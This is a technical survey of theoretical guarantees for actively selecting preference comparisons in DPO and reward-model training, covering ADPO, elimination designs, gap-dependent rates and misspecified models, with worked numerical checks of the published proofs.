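ADPO keeps a matrix H that starts at λI. In each round it uses the current estimate of θ to compute a weight w = β²σ′ for every unlabelled comparison. It requests a label for the comparison with the largest w zᵀH⁻¹z, then adds w zzᵀ to H. This multiplies the determinant of H by 1 + w zᵀH⁻¹z, so the rule is a greedy form of D-optimal design.

APO, the algorithm of Das et al., chooses the comparison with the largest leverage zᵀH⁻¹z, without the weight w. Suppose β = 1 and one comparison has leverage 0.5 and a predicted logit of 4, while another has leverage 0.2 and a predicted logit of 0.5. APO requests the first. ADPO, which includes w, scores them at 0.009 and 0.047 and requests the second, because the outcome of the first is nearly certain.

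ADPO also never revises an old weight, which avoids the obstacle that refitting created in APO's proof. But H therefore contains weights from early, poor estimates.

Poor estimates can also distort the selection, as they did in the pilot-sample simulation of Mukherjee and colleagues. Kveton and colleagues guard against this by moving each predicted logit three standard errors towards zero, stopping at zero, before computing σ′. A predicted logit of 5 with a standard error of 1 then becomes 2, which raises σ′ from 0.0066 to 0.105. Removing this safeguard did not change the trends in their simulations as n grew.

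ADPO+ is for datasets that are already fully labelled, so it cannot reduce the cost of labelling. It fits θ to the whole dataset, uses that fit to compute the weights, and selects a subset for training. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, therefore classify it as a way to save computation.

### Assumptions, and the limit of one label per prompt

The theorem rests on four assumptions:

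- The policy is log-linear, and some θ⋆ generates the labels through the logit β(zᵀθ⋆ − b).
- Feature differences and parameters have length at most 1.
- The weight β²σ′ stays between two positive constants, c_min and c_max.
- The pool is diverse enough that the best unlabelled comparison is never much less informative than the best comparison overall.

The length limits cap how strong a preference the model can express. If the reference policy's parameter also has length at most 1, no logit exceeds 2β. The highest preference probability is then 88% at β = 1 and 55% at β = 0.1.

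The diversity assumption replaces something that earlier analyses had for free. When an algorithm may label the same comparison repeatedly, its choice has the largest score in the whole pool by definition. ADPO labels each prompt at most once, so the comparison with the largest score may be one it has already used. Kveton and colleagues therefore assume that for some constant κ ≥ 1, in every round and for every comparison in the pool,

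w zᵀH⁻¹z ≤ κ × (the score of the comparison that ADPO selects).

This κ is unrelated to the κ that Das et al. use for 1/γ. With repeated labels, κ = 1. Kveton and colleagues acknowledge that they derive no upper bound on κ without repeated labels.

The earlier pool of 10,000 comparisons, of which only 100 lie along the second feature, shows how large κ may need to be. With λ = 1 and every weight equal to 1/4, ADPO alternates between the two features until it has used up the 100 rare comparisons, then labels only common ones. After 1,000 labels, a rare comparison has 8.7 times the score of a common one, so κ must be at least 8.7. Just before the pool runs out, κ must be at least 95.

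Here κ grows in proportion to n, so the bound on the leverage, which is proportional to κd/n, stops falling. It should stop falling for this pool, because only 100 labels about the second feature can be collected. The rate d/√n therefore holds only where every direction has plenty of comparisons relative to the budget. An analyst can check this by computing κ during selection, because computing the scores doesn't require knowing θ⋆.

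*FisherSFT* (Deb, Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2025) reuses the assumption for supervised fine-tuning, where an algorithm selects example sentences for a language model to imitate. It also treats κ as a given constant.

### Combining the two theorems

Let H⋆ be λI plus the Hessian at θ⋆, and let Δ = θ̂ − θ⋆. As before, the logit error is at most the weighted parameter error ‖Δ‖_(H⋆) times the square root of the leverage zᵀH⋆⁻¹z.

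Theorem 3 in the paper bounds the parameter error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖Δ‖_(H⋆) ≤ β √( (d/c_min) ln((1 + c_min n/λ)/δ) ) + 2√λ.

Its proof uses the self-normalized noise bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. Theorem 4 bounds the leverage through the sum-of-leverages argument. For every comparison in the pool,

zᵀH⋆⁻¹z ≤ [c_max³ / (c_min λ ln(1 + c_max/λ))] × κd ln(1 + c_max n/(λd)) / n.

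Multiplying the first bound by the square root of the second gives d/√n, up to logarithms and the constants. This is the main result, Theorem 2, which is stated without κ, c_min and λ.

Kveton and colleagues say that a union bound over the N comparisons in the pool would give √(d ln N ln(1/δ)/n) instead, but do not prove this. Jun and colleagues' interval for a single comparison can't be used to prove it because that interval requires a fixed design.

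### A gap in the proof of Theorem 3

The proof of Theorem 3 begins with the inequality

ℓ(θ̂) ≥ ℓ(θ⋆) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀMΔ,

where ℓ is the summed loss, g is its gradient at θ⋆ and M is its Hessian at θ⋆. Kveton and colleagues justify this by noting that M has no negative eigenvalues. That makes the loss convex, but convexity gives the inequality only without its last term. The last term requires the loss to curve at least as strongly between θ⋆ and θ̂ as it does at θ⋆ itself.

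A single label gives a counterexample. Let d = 1, β = 1, z = 1, b = 0 and θ⋆ = 0, and suppose the labeller chooses the first answer. The loss is ln(1 + e^−θ), which has value 0.693, slope −1/2 and curvature 1/4 at zero. At θ = 1 the inequality requires the loss to be at least 0.693 − 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.318, but it is 0.313. At θ = 4, which is outside the permitted range, the lower bound is 0.693 and the loss is 0.018. The inequality fails at every θ except zero, because the sigmoid is steepest at zero and so the curvature falls in both directions. More labels on the same comparison don't fix this, because they multiply the curvature by the same number at every θ.

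The repair is to use the smallest curvature that the assumptions allow, as Zhu and colleagues do for a fixed dataset. Let V = (λ/c_min)I + Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ. At every permitted θ the Hessian is at least c_min Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ, and the remaining steps then give

‖Δ‖_V ≤ (β/c_min) √( d ln((1 + c_min n/λ)/δ) ) + 2√(λ/c_min).

Multiplying the right-hand side of Theorem 3 by √(c_max/c_min) makes the theorem correct, because H⋆ is at most c_max V. This factor is 1.5 if logits lie between −2 and 2, and 6.1 if they lie between −5 and 5. Han and colleagues use the same minimum-curvature step in their proof for log-linear DPO, where the comparisons are independent draws from a fixed design.

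Theorem 4 also needs a correction. Its proof has to express zᵀH⁻¹z in terms of the weighted score w zᵀH⁻¹z, which requires dividing by w, or by c_min in the worst case. The published version multiplies by c_max instead. With the correct factor, the fraction in square brackets becomes c_max²/(c_min² λ ln(1 + c_max/λ)). The difference is easy to see when β is small. For 100 labels with z = 1, β = 0.1, λ = 1 and nearly even choices, each label adds only 0.0025 to H⋆, so H⋆ is 1.25 and the leverage is 0.8. The printed bound is about 0.000006, and the corrected bound is 0.9.

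At β = 1 with logits of at most 2, this correction multiplies the bound on the logit error by 6.2. The repair to Theorem 3 does not increase the leading term further if one measures both factors with V instead of H⋆. Neither change affects the rate in d and n.

Another problem affects only ADPO+. The noise bound requires the noise in each selected label to have mean zero, but ADPO+ computes its weights from all the labels, including those of the comparisons it is about to select, so this condition may fail. The labels affect the weights only through one fitted parameter, so the distortion is probably small when there are many more labels than features, but the theorem does not cover it. Fitting the weights to a separate set of labels would avoid the problem.

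The corrected proof works for any weights between c_min and c_max, including equal weights for all comparisons. Like the bound of Das et al., it therefore gives no better guarantee for an algorithm that uses earlier answers to find informative comparisons.

### The rate with realistic numbers

Two vectors of length at most 1 are at most 2 apart, so under the paper's assumptions no logit error can exceed 2. The table compares this limit with the rate d/√n, without constants or logarithms, at the largest sample sizes marked on the plots of the two main experiments.

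| Experiment | Features | Labels | d/√n | Labels at which d/√n reaches 2 | Comparisons in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR image features | 384 | 32,768 | 2.1 | 36,864 | 65,536 |
| Language models on Nectar | 4,096 | 4,096 | 64 | 4.2 million | 5,000 |

For the language models, the rate is 32 times the largest possible error. Collecting more labels cannot make it informative, because the pool has only 5,000 prompts and each receives at most one label. Even the unproved rate √(d ln N / n) would fall to 2 only after about 8,700 labels.

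Constants and logarithms make the bound far looser. After both corrections, the bound for 4,096 features is vacuous below about 480 billion labels, assuming β = 1, λ = 1, δ = 0.05, logits of at most 2 and κ = 1, the most favourable value.

### From logit error to the value of the policy

Han and colleagues directly bound the shortfall of the policy, which is what a DPO user cares about. They measure a policy by the objective that DPO starts from, expected reward minus the penalty. The shortfall from the best policy equals β times the KL divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Near the optimum, this divergence grows with the square of the parameter error. With n labels, the shortfall therefore falls as 1/n, while the logit error falls as 1/√n.

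For a fixed design D and a log-linear policy, their bound is proportional to

tr(I(θ⋆) Σ_D⁻¹) / n,

where Σ_D is the average of β²zzᵀ over the design and I(θ⋆) measures how much the optimal policy's answers change with each parameter. A D-optimal design treats all directions alike. Minimising this trace puts more labels on directions that change what the policy writes. Since θ⋆ is unknown, they compute I at the reference policy, and they prove that this costs little if the optimal policy is close to it.

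They also prove a lower bound with the same trace and describe the two bounds as matching. The bounds depend on n and the design in the same way, but the upper bound's constant contains the number of features, 1/δ and the square of the inverse curvature constant. With 4,096 features, δ = 0.05 and logits of at most 2, the upper bound is at least 7 million times the lower bound.

In simulations with 12 features, the shortfall was 4% to 44% smaller with their design than with Dope. They also trained Pythia-2.8B on half and on 60% of the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic's dataset. GPT-4.1, used as the judge, chose the policy trained on their selection more often than the one trained on an arbitrary subset of the same size. This test did not include another active method.

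### Simulations with image features

Kveton and colleagues first tested their algorithms on data built to satisfy the log-linear model. They took 384 features from a ResNet-50 image network, picked one CIFAR-10 class as positive, and computed 65,536 feature differences, each between a random positive and a random negative image. A logistic model fitted to these differences generated the labels. They compared ADPO and ADPO+ with uniform sampling, the practical version of APO, and a rule from Muldrew and colleagues that picks the comparisons with the largest predicted reward gaps. Under the Bradley-Terry model, for feature differences of a given length, labels carry less information as the predicted gap grows.

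ADPO+ did best on all three measures: maximum logit error, average logit error and the share of pairs in the wrong order. Uniform sampling reached its lowest maximum error at 32,768 comparisons, and ADPO+ matched that with fewer than 8,192. It matched APO's lowest maximum error with less than half as many comparisons as APO used. But ADPO+ had access to all 65,536 labels when it chose its subset, so it reduced training computation but not the number of labels needed.

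Even the computational saving is partly circular. The simulation defines θ⋆ as the DPO fit to the full dataset, and ADPO+ takes its weights from that same fit. For a linear model, an analyst who has this fit has nothing left to estimate. The saving makes more sense for a language model, where fitting one layer takes much less compute than training the whole network.

This definition of θ⋆ also understates every method's error, because the labels in each subset are also used to fit θ⋆. At n = 65,536 all the errors would be zero. In large samples, a fit to a random half of the data is only about 0.7 times as far from the full fit as from the parameter that generated the labels.

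ADPO's results are more directly relevant to labelling costs because it used only the labels it requested. It ranked second on maximum logit error and was never worse than uniform sampling, APO or the reward-gap rule. At larger sample sizes it beat all three on every measure. Kveton and colleagues do not report how many labels ADPO saved. Results on CIFAR-100 followed the same pattern, and the methods also improved on the baselines with β = 2 and β = 5.

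APO's practical version chooses comparisons from the features alone, while ADPO also uses earlier labels to estimate which comparisons are close. ADPO's lead over APO is therefore evidence that using earlier labels helps, which the experiments of Das et al. could not provide. However, the conditions probably favoured ADPO. The logistic model learned from data in which the positive image always won, so many simulated preferences are likely to be lopsided, and ADPO's weights matter most when some comparisons are lopsided and others are not.

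### Tests on Llama-3.2 and Phi-3

The language-model tests used Llama-3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Phi-3 on 5,000 prompts from Nectar, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The features were 4,096-dimensional embeddings from each model's last hidden layer. Logit error can't be computed without a known θ⋆, so Kveton and colleagues measured accuracy, log loss and the margin, which is the average predicted logit in favour of the preferred answer.

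ADPO+ had the best log loss and the best margin on both models. Its lead in log loss is stronger evidence than its lead in margin, because a model can increase its margin by being overconfident, whereas log loss penalises overconfidence. ADPO, the version that would save labels, was among the best three of the five methods at larger sample sizes. This is weak evidence in its favour, since a method ranked at random would place in the top three 60% of the time.

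The methods showed no clear order in accuracy, which ranged from roughly 74% to 82% for Llama-3.2 and from 68% to 76% for Phi-3. The small pool limits how much the methods can differ, because any two selections of 4,096 prompts from 5,000 share at least 3,192. The metrics, as defined, also average over all 5,000 prompts, so at that sample size 82% of the scored prompts were in the training set. Kveton and colleagues suggest a different reason, that many of the paired answers are of similar quality. The predicted logits for these pairs are then close to zero, and a slight change in the model can reverse the predicted order.

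## Guarantees when only the ordering matters

Someone who only wants to know which answer people prefer doesn't need accurate logits. If the confidence interval for a comparison's logit lies entirely above zero, the sign is clear however wide the interval is, and further labels on that comparison can't improve the prediction. D-optimal and G-optimal designs may still allocate labels to it, because they depend only on the widths of the intervals. Zhao and Jun base two selection methods on this observation.

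The table compares the two goals for one comparison that many people label. It uses large-sample theory and 95% intervals centred on the true logit.

| True logit | Labels until the interval excludes zero | Labels until the logit is known to within 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,540 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 102 |
| 1 | 20 | 122 |
| 2 | 9 | 229 |

At a logit of 2, learning the sign takes 1/25 as many labels as estimating the value. For logits below 0.4, learning the sign takes more labels than estimating the value, and the number needed grows without limit as the logit approaches zero.

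### Dividing leverage by the squared logit

Zhao and Jun require the fitted model to order every comparison in the pool correctly, which it does if each logit error is smaller than the size of the true logit. For a fixed design, the error is at most proportional to the square root of the leverage, so what matters is the leverage divided by the squared logit. Let π(z) be the share of labels on comparison z, and let H(π) = Σ π(z) σ′(zᵀθ⋆) z zᵀ be the average information per label. The best design minimises the largest such ratio in the pool, and its value measures how hard the problem is:

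ρ⋆ = min over π of max over z of zᵀH(π)⁻¹z / (zᵀθ⋆)².

The number of labels required is proportional to ρ⋆, up to logarithmic factors. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem implies that ρ⋆ is at most d/(γΔ²), where Δ is the smallest absolute logit in the pool. ρ⋆ can be far smaller than this bound when only a few comparisons are close.

In Zhao and Jun's example, each of d comparisons lies along its own feature. All but one have a logit of 1, and the last is a close comparison with a small logit. With d = 100 and that logit set to 0.1, ρ⋆ is 905, and the best design puts 44% of its labels on the close comparison. A G-optimal design puts about 1% there, which raises the largest ratio to 51,000.

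When comparisons share features, the best design may put no labels on the closest comparison. Let θ⋆ = (1, −0.9), and let the pool contain (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1). The logits are 1, −0.9 and 0.01, so only the third sign is hard to determine. Putting all n labels on the third comparison estimates its logit with variance 4/n. Splitting them between the other two estimates the same logit with variance 0.2/n, because each of those comparisons measures one weight separately, with a feature value ten times as large.

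### Elimination in rounds

The best design depends on θ⋆, so the first of Zhao and Jun's algorithms learns it along the way. A warm-up stage collects labels according to a G-optimal design and fits an initial estimate. The algorithm then works in rounds with a target error ε of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. In each round it:

- uses the previous estimate to compute a design that brings the logit error below ε on every comparison still in play,
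- collects the labels and fits θ to that round's labels alone,
- removes every comparison whose fitted logit exceeds ε in absolute value.

The sign of a removed comparison is clear because its fitted logit is further from zero than the possible error. Any comparison with a true logit above 2ε is removed by the end of the round. The design may still include removed comparisons if labeling them helps estimate the remaining ones, as in the three-comparison example. If the smallest logit is 0.1, six rounds are enough to remove every comparison.

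The label-complexity theorem bounds the total, with probability at least 1 − δ, by a constant times

R·ln(R²N²/δ)·(ρ⋆ + ρ₀) + ln(R²N²/δ)·dG/γ₀ + R·d².

Here N is the number of comparisons in the pool, R = ⌈log₂(4/Δ)⌉ is the number of rounds, and γ₀ is the smallest value of σ′ at the pool's true logits. The fixed-design interval of Jun and colleagues applies when leverage is below 1/G, where G = 64(d ln 6 + ln((2 + N)/δ)). The term ρ₀, which is included to keep that interval valid, is 3G times the lowest maximum leverage that any design can achieve. The last term accounts for rounding the design to whole labels.

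Zhao and Jun describe this as the first guarantee for active preference learning that adapts to the difficulty of the problem. However, only ρ⋆ adapts to the gaps. In the example with 100 features and δ = 0.05, ρ⋆ is 905, while ρ₀ is about 18 million and dG/γ₀ is about 6 million. ρ⋆ would be the largest of the three only if the smallest logit fell below about 0.0005.

### The lower bound

No algorithm can do much better than ρ⋆ in its dependence on the gaps. Consider any parameter θ that reverses at least one comparison. An algorithm that is reliable on every possible problem must distinguish θ from θ⋆, so its labels must carry enough evidence to tell them apart. Zhao and Jun measure that evidence by KL divergence and show that the expected number of labels is at least

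ln(1/(2.4δ)) × T,

where 1/T is the evidence per label against the hardest such θ, under the best design for exposing it.

For one comparison with a logit of 1 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 19 labels. A majority vote of 11 people would be right 95% of the time at that logit, but an algorithm that isn't given the logit can't determine that 11 labels are enough.

The comparison with ρ⋆ takes two steps. The hardest θ to rule out is one that moves some comparison's logit just past zero while changing the other labels' probabilities as little as possible. Weighted by the information matrix, the squared size of that move is (zᵀθ⋆)² divided by the leverage, the inverse of the ratio in ρ⋆. A label whose logit changes by s carries at most s²/8 of evidence, whereas the information matrix gives it weight σ′s², which is at least γs². Hence T ≥ 8γρ⋆. (The paper writes κ_B for γ.)

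The leading term ρ⋆ is therefore at most 1/(8γ) times T. This factor is 0.6 if logits stay within 1 of zero and 19 if they stay within 5. A factor below one doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the theorem multiplies ρ⋆ by further constants and logarithms. The match doesn't cover ρ₀ or the warm-up, which dominate the upper bound in the example.

### Collecting the labels again

After the last round, every comparison has a clear sign, but the signs come from several fits. A developer wants one reward model, but the fixed-design interval would not apply to a fit on all the labels from the rounds. The algorithm therefore collects new labels for the entire list of comparisons and fits the final model to those labels alone. The new labels had no influence on the list, so the list counts as a fixed design.

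This doubles the number of labels used in the rounds, but not in the warm-up. The proof's label count leaves out the extra stage, but the theorem's unspecified constant can absorb it. Using a confidence set that allows adaptive selection instead would widen each interval by a factor of about √d, and so multiply the number of labels by about d. Doubling requires far fewer labels, provided that labellers answer afresh each time.

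The argument for the final model has a small gap. When a fitted logit exceeds ε, the true logit has the same sign but may be much smaller, say ε/10. The final fit can also be off by up to ε, so it can reverse that comparison. Removing a comparison only when its fitted logit exceeds 2ε closes the gap, because the true logit then exceeds ε. The change adds at most one round.

### What the algorithm must know

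Before it starts, the algorithm needs the whole pool with its features, the failure probability δ and a lower bound on γ₀, which amounts to knowing how lopsided the most lopsided comparison is. It doesn't need the smallest gap in advance, since it finds that as it removes comparisons. The algorithm never stops if the pool contains an exact tie.

The dependence on γ₀ comes from the warm-up. With 4,096 features, 10,000 comparisons, logits of at most 1 and δ = 0.05, the warm-up needs about 650 billion labels under the formula.

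### The greedy rule

Zhao and Jun's second algorithm avoids both the optimisation and the need for γ₀. In each round it labels the comparison with the largest value of

half-width of the interval − |fitted logit|.

The greedy rule picks the comparison with the largest value of half-width minus absolute fitted logit, which is how far the interval would have to shrink before it excluded zero. Suppose one comparison has half-width 1.5 and fitted logit 2, and another has half-width 0.6 and fitted logit 0.1. Their scores are −0.5 and 0.5, so the rule picks the second. APO, which uses only leverage, would pick the first. Uncertainty sampling, an older heuristic that picks the comparison with the fitted logit closest to zero, would also pick the second. But it doesn't take width into account, so it can keep labelling a close comparison while others remain poorly estimated.

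The only label-complexity guarantee for the greedy rule is for the example in which every comparison has its own feature. Width-only selection spreads its labels almost evenly there, so it must give every comparison as many labels as the one closest to a tie requires. That takes d/ε² labels up to constants and logarithms, where ε is now the smallest logit. The greedy rule stops labelling a comparison once its sign is clear, so it needs d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200.

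The constants are large. With the printed interval and δ = 0.05, width-only selection needs about 9.7 million labels and the greedy rule about 173,000. Both counts ignore the interval's minimum sample size. Because the features are separate, we can apply the interval to each one individually, which makes the minimum about 3,400 labels for each comparison with a logit of 1. Including this minimum reduces the greedy rule's advantage from a factor of 56 to about 26. That figure excludes a further logarithm needed when the stopping time depends on the labels.

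No theorem covers the greedy rule when comparisons share features, and the rule can be inefficient in that case. In the three-comparison example, it soon determines the signs of (1, 0) and (0, 1), then keeps labelling (0.1, 0.1). Labelling the first two comparisons again instead would determine the sign of (0.1, 0.1) with about a twentieth of the labels.

### Experiments on dialogues and synthetic pools

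Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. They kept the language model Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) frozen, trained a linear reward on its embeddings, and collected labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 random splits of the data, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random sampling, uncertainty sampling, selective sampling (which takes the first comparison whose sign is still uncertain), APO and D-optimal design. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. In an earlier version of the paper, the greedy rule also did best on UltraFeedback. On Nectar it led early, but uncertainty sampling later caught up.

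They also used the trained rewards to choose the best of eight answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 1,000 new prompts, and evaluated the choices with two larger reward models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The greedy rule did better than all five alternatives under both models at three labelling budgets, although some confidence intervals included zero. Its margin over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones. These results use one recorded label per comparison, so they don't test the repeated labelling that the theory relies on.

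A synthetic experiment compared the algorithm that works in rounds with five alternatives. The pool had 100 comparisons in 15 dimensions, of which 60 had logits between 0.61 and 1 in absolute value and 40 were short, with logits between 0.045 and 0.09. At both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, the algorithm determined the signs of more comparisons than any alternative. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest because it concentrated on the 40 short comparisons, which share one direction, and left the other 60 uncertain.

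The experiment supports the design's basic idea but doesn't verify the guarantee, because the tested version differs from the one in the theorem. It uses 75 warm-up labels where the formula requires at least 6.5 million, and it reuses every label instead of collecting a fresh set. The score also counts a sign as determined when an approximate interval excludes zero, without checking whether the sign is correct.

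### When only the best answer matters

For a policy that only has to find the best answer to each prompt, the relevant gap is the difference in reward between that answer and any worse one. Ji et al. show that an algorithm can eventually stop requesting labels if this gap is always at least some Δ > 0.

In this setting, prompts arrive one at a time. The algorithm picks two answers and requests a label only if the square root of the pair's leverage, ignoring curvature, exceeds a threshold Γ. The leverages of all labelled pairs sum to order d up to logarithms, so the algorithm makes at most about d/Γ² requests, however many prompts arrive. When it doesn't request a label, it loses at most 2βΓ in reward, where β is the radius of its confidence set. If 2βΓ is below Δ, the loss must be zero, because every mistake loses at least Δ. Since β is of order √d/γ, this gives a total of order d²/Δ² labels,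 with a factor 1/γ² among the constants. The total reward lost also stops growing.

The user must know Δ in advance to set Γ. When Δ is unknown, Ji et al. suggest a grid search. With d = 4,096 features and a gap of Δ = 0.1, d²/Δ² is about 1.7 billion, so the number of requests stops growing only after far more labels than developers collect.

The theory does not cover their language-model version, also called ADPO. This version requests a label when the predicted reward difference is small and otherwise trains on its own predicted label. Starting from Zephyr-7B before preference training, it used 32,000 labels and averaged 59.01 on six benchmarks. Ordinary DPO averaged 58.66 with 62,000 labels. But DPO had already reached 58.60 after 35,700, so the halved label count is weak evidence for active selection. When Ji et al. trained only on the requested labels, the average fell to between 58.44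 and 58.50, below ordinary DPO. The gain therefore seems to depend on the self-generated labels and not on the selection rule alone. The gain was also uneven, with the score rising by 3.6 points on TruthfulQA and falling by 1.2 on the arithmetic test GSM8K.

### Exponential convergence on existing data

A gap also changes the rate for a dataset that already exists. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that the expected reward lost by their method is at most

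exp(−n/(C·H)),

once n is large enough. C depends on the largest possible reward. The hardness H is the largest value of zᵀV⁻¹z/(zᵀθ⋆)² over comparisons between a prompt's best answer and another answer, where V is the average of z zᵀ in the dataset. Apart from curvature, this is the ratio that Zhao and Jun minimise, but here the data fix the design and only comparisons with the best answer count.

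The rate is exponential because an estimation error matters only when it is large enough to reverse the order. Mukherjee and colleagues' bound for misordered pairs is exponential for the same reason.

Chen and Tan's method computes how often each answer won, converts the win rates to log-odds, and combines them with weights chosen to minimise the variance of each estimated reward difference. It doesn't require knowing H. But the theorem keeps each pair's share of the labels fixed as n grows, so every labelled pair eventually has many labels. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, which makes every win rate 0 or 1.

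They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent up to a constant. For each problem in which one comparison is clearly the hardest, they construct a second problem, at most eight times as hard, and show that no method can beat a rate of this form on both problems.

### How much near-ties matter

Exponential convergence is compatible with the 1/√n worst case, which Chen and Tan also prove for their method at every n. For any fixed gap, the error eventually falls exponentially, but at any given n some gaps are still too small to detect. The table shows this for two answers, using large-sample theory.

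| Reward gap | Labels until a 95% interval excludes zero | Chance of picking the worse answer after 1,000 labels | Expected reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15 million | 49% | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 154,000 | 44% | 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 6,150 | 21% | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 1,540 | 6% | 0.006 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 0.1% | 0.0002 |

The loss is greatest at a gap of about 0.05, where mistakes are still common and reduce reward noticeably. At a gap of 0.001, the choice is almost random after 1,000 labels, but a mistake loses almost no reward. Guaranteeing that every pair is in the right order therefore requires the most labels for the pairs with the smallest gaps, where those labels add the least reward.

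It also becomes harder to satisfy as the pool grows. If 10,000 logits follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the one closest to zero is typically about 0.0001 away. Finding its sign by labelling it directly would take about a billion labels, and doubling the pool would roughly quadruple that number.

Guarantees that average over comparisons avoid this problem because close pairs weaken them only in proportion to their number. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* shows that the share of correctly ordered pairs is at least the share with a true logit of k or more, minus the mean squared logit error divided by k². If 90% of pairs have logits of at least 1 and the root-mean-square error is 0.2, the model orders at least 86% of pairs correctly.

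Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) relate the number of near-ties to the reward lost in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*. They assume that the best answer's chance of beating a rival is within t of 1/2 for at most a fraction c·t^(α/(1−α)) of prompts, where c is a constant and α is between 0 and 1. A larger α means fewer near-ties. Let E be the squared reward error, summed over a prompt's answers and averaged over prompts. For any estimator, they bound the average reward lost by a constant times E^(1/(3−2α)). Without the near-tie assumption, the exponent is 1/3.

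These exponents are conservative. The reward lost on a prompt is at most √2 times the size of the error vector for that prompt, so the average loss is at most √(2E) however many near-ties there are. Treating close and clear prompts separately improves the exponent to 1/(2 − α). If E falls as 1/n, the loss then falls as 1/√n in the worst case, and the rate approaches 1/n as near-ties become rare.

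A developer can also stop Zhao and Jun's elimination early. After six rounds the target error is 1/32, and with high probability every comparison not yet eliminated has a logit of at most 1/16. People prefer the better answer in such a pair at most 51.6% of the time.

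## When the preference model is wrong

Nearly all the guarantees so far assume that some permitted parameter generates the labels. If none does, the estimate θ̂ still converges as labels accumulate. It converges to the permitted parameter with the lowest expected log loss, written θ°. White (1982) gave a general theory of this case in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, following earlier work by Berk and Huber.

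Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) sketch the reason. By the law of large numbers, the average log loss of any fixed θ approaches its expected value. This equals the expected loss of the true probabilities, which does not depend on θ, plus the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. In the limit, minimising the loss therefore minimises the divergence. For preference data, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that this divergence is an average over comparisons, weighted by how often each one appears in the data.

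If the model is well specified, these weights don't affect the limit, because θ⋆ makes the divergence zero on every comparison. If the model is misspecified, no parameter does this, so the limit θ° depends on which comparisons the analyst labels.

### A limit that depends on the questions

Suppose the true logit is 1 at both z = 1 and z = 2, and an analyst fits a line through the origin, θz. No slope fits both points. With an even mix of labels, the expected log loss is lowest where

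(σ(1) − σ(θ)) + 2(σ(1) − σ(2θ)) = 0,

which gives θ ≈ 0.61. The last column of the table shows how far the fitted model's log loss exceeds that of the true probabilities, averaged equally over the two comparisons.

| Labels at | Limit of the slope | Fitted logit at z = 1 | Fitted logit at z = 2 | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.041 |
| Both equally | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.22 | 0.010 |
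| z = 2 only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.013 |

An information-seeking rule chooses z = 2. At a slope of 0.5, a label there carries information 0.79, against 0.24 at z = 1, and z = 2 is more informative at every slope from zero to 1.6. A rule that ignores curvature makes the same choice because z = 2 has the larger magnitude. The estimated slope then converges to 0.5, and the model predicts a 62% preference at z = 1, where the true figure is 73%. After 10,000 labels, the usual 95% interval for the logit at z = 1 runs from 0.48 to 0.52. This interval excludes the true value of 1, and further labels only make it narrower.

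Other measures of error are less affected. All three fits put both comparisons in the right order, and labelling only z = 2 gives nearly the same average log loss as the even mix. Labelling only z = 1, the less informative comparison, gives the worst average. The lasting error comes from a mismatch between the comparisons labelled and those the model will be used on, which active selection can create. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) similarly illustrates that skewed sampling harms predictions elsewhere when the model class is wrong but not when it is right.

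### Two parts of the error

Write f(z) for the true logit of a comparison. The error in its fitted logit is at most

|zᵀ(θ̂ − θ°)| + |zᵀθ° − f(z)|.

Only the first term shrinks as labels accumulate. In the example, the logit at z = 1 has a standard error of 0.11 and a lasting error of 0.5 after 100 labels at z = 2.

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, prove a finite-sample bound on the distance between the estimate and its limit, for a fixed list of d items whose preference probabilities may follow any pattern. The squared weighted distance is of order d/n, the same rate as in the well-specified case. The proof for a fixed dataset carries over because it only requires that the gradient of the loss at the target be zero apart from label noise. Each comparison contributes zero in expectation at θ⋆, whereas the individual contributions at θ° are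 not zero but cancel over the dataset, since θ° minimises the expected loss on exactly those comparisons.

Under adaptive selection, the mix of comparisons depends on the labels, so the contributions need not cancel at any parameter fixed in advance. The self-normalized noise bound still holds, but it shows only that θ̂ is close to the best fit for the comparisons labeled so far, and that best fit can change as selection continues.

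White's theory also corrects the standard errors, using the sandwich covariance formula. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a public leaderboard based on users' votes between two models' answers, adopts the formula for this reason. With the even mix above, the correction widens the interval by about 3%. The corrected interval covers θ° but does not measure how far θ° is from the true logits.

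### Rewards outside the family

In the example a reward exists, but it is not linear in the feature. More features or a neural network can reduce this kind of error. DPO has a similar problem, because its reward comes from the language model itself. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that a model with d parameters can express only a d-dimensional set of reward functions, while there are far more than d possible prompts and answers. Even if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, DPO can only choose the closest member of that set, weighting each pair by its number of labels.

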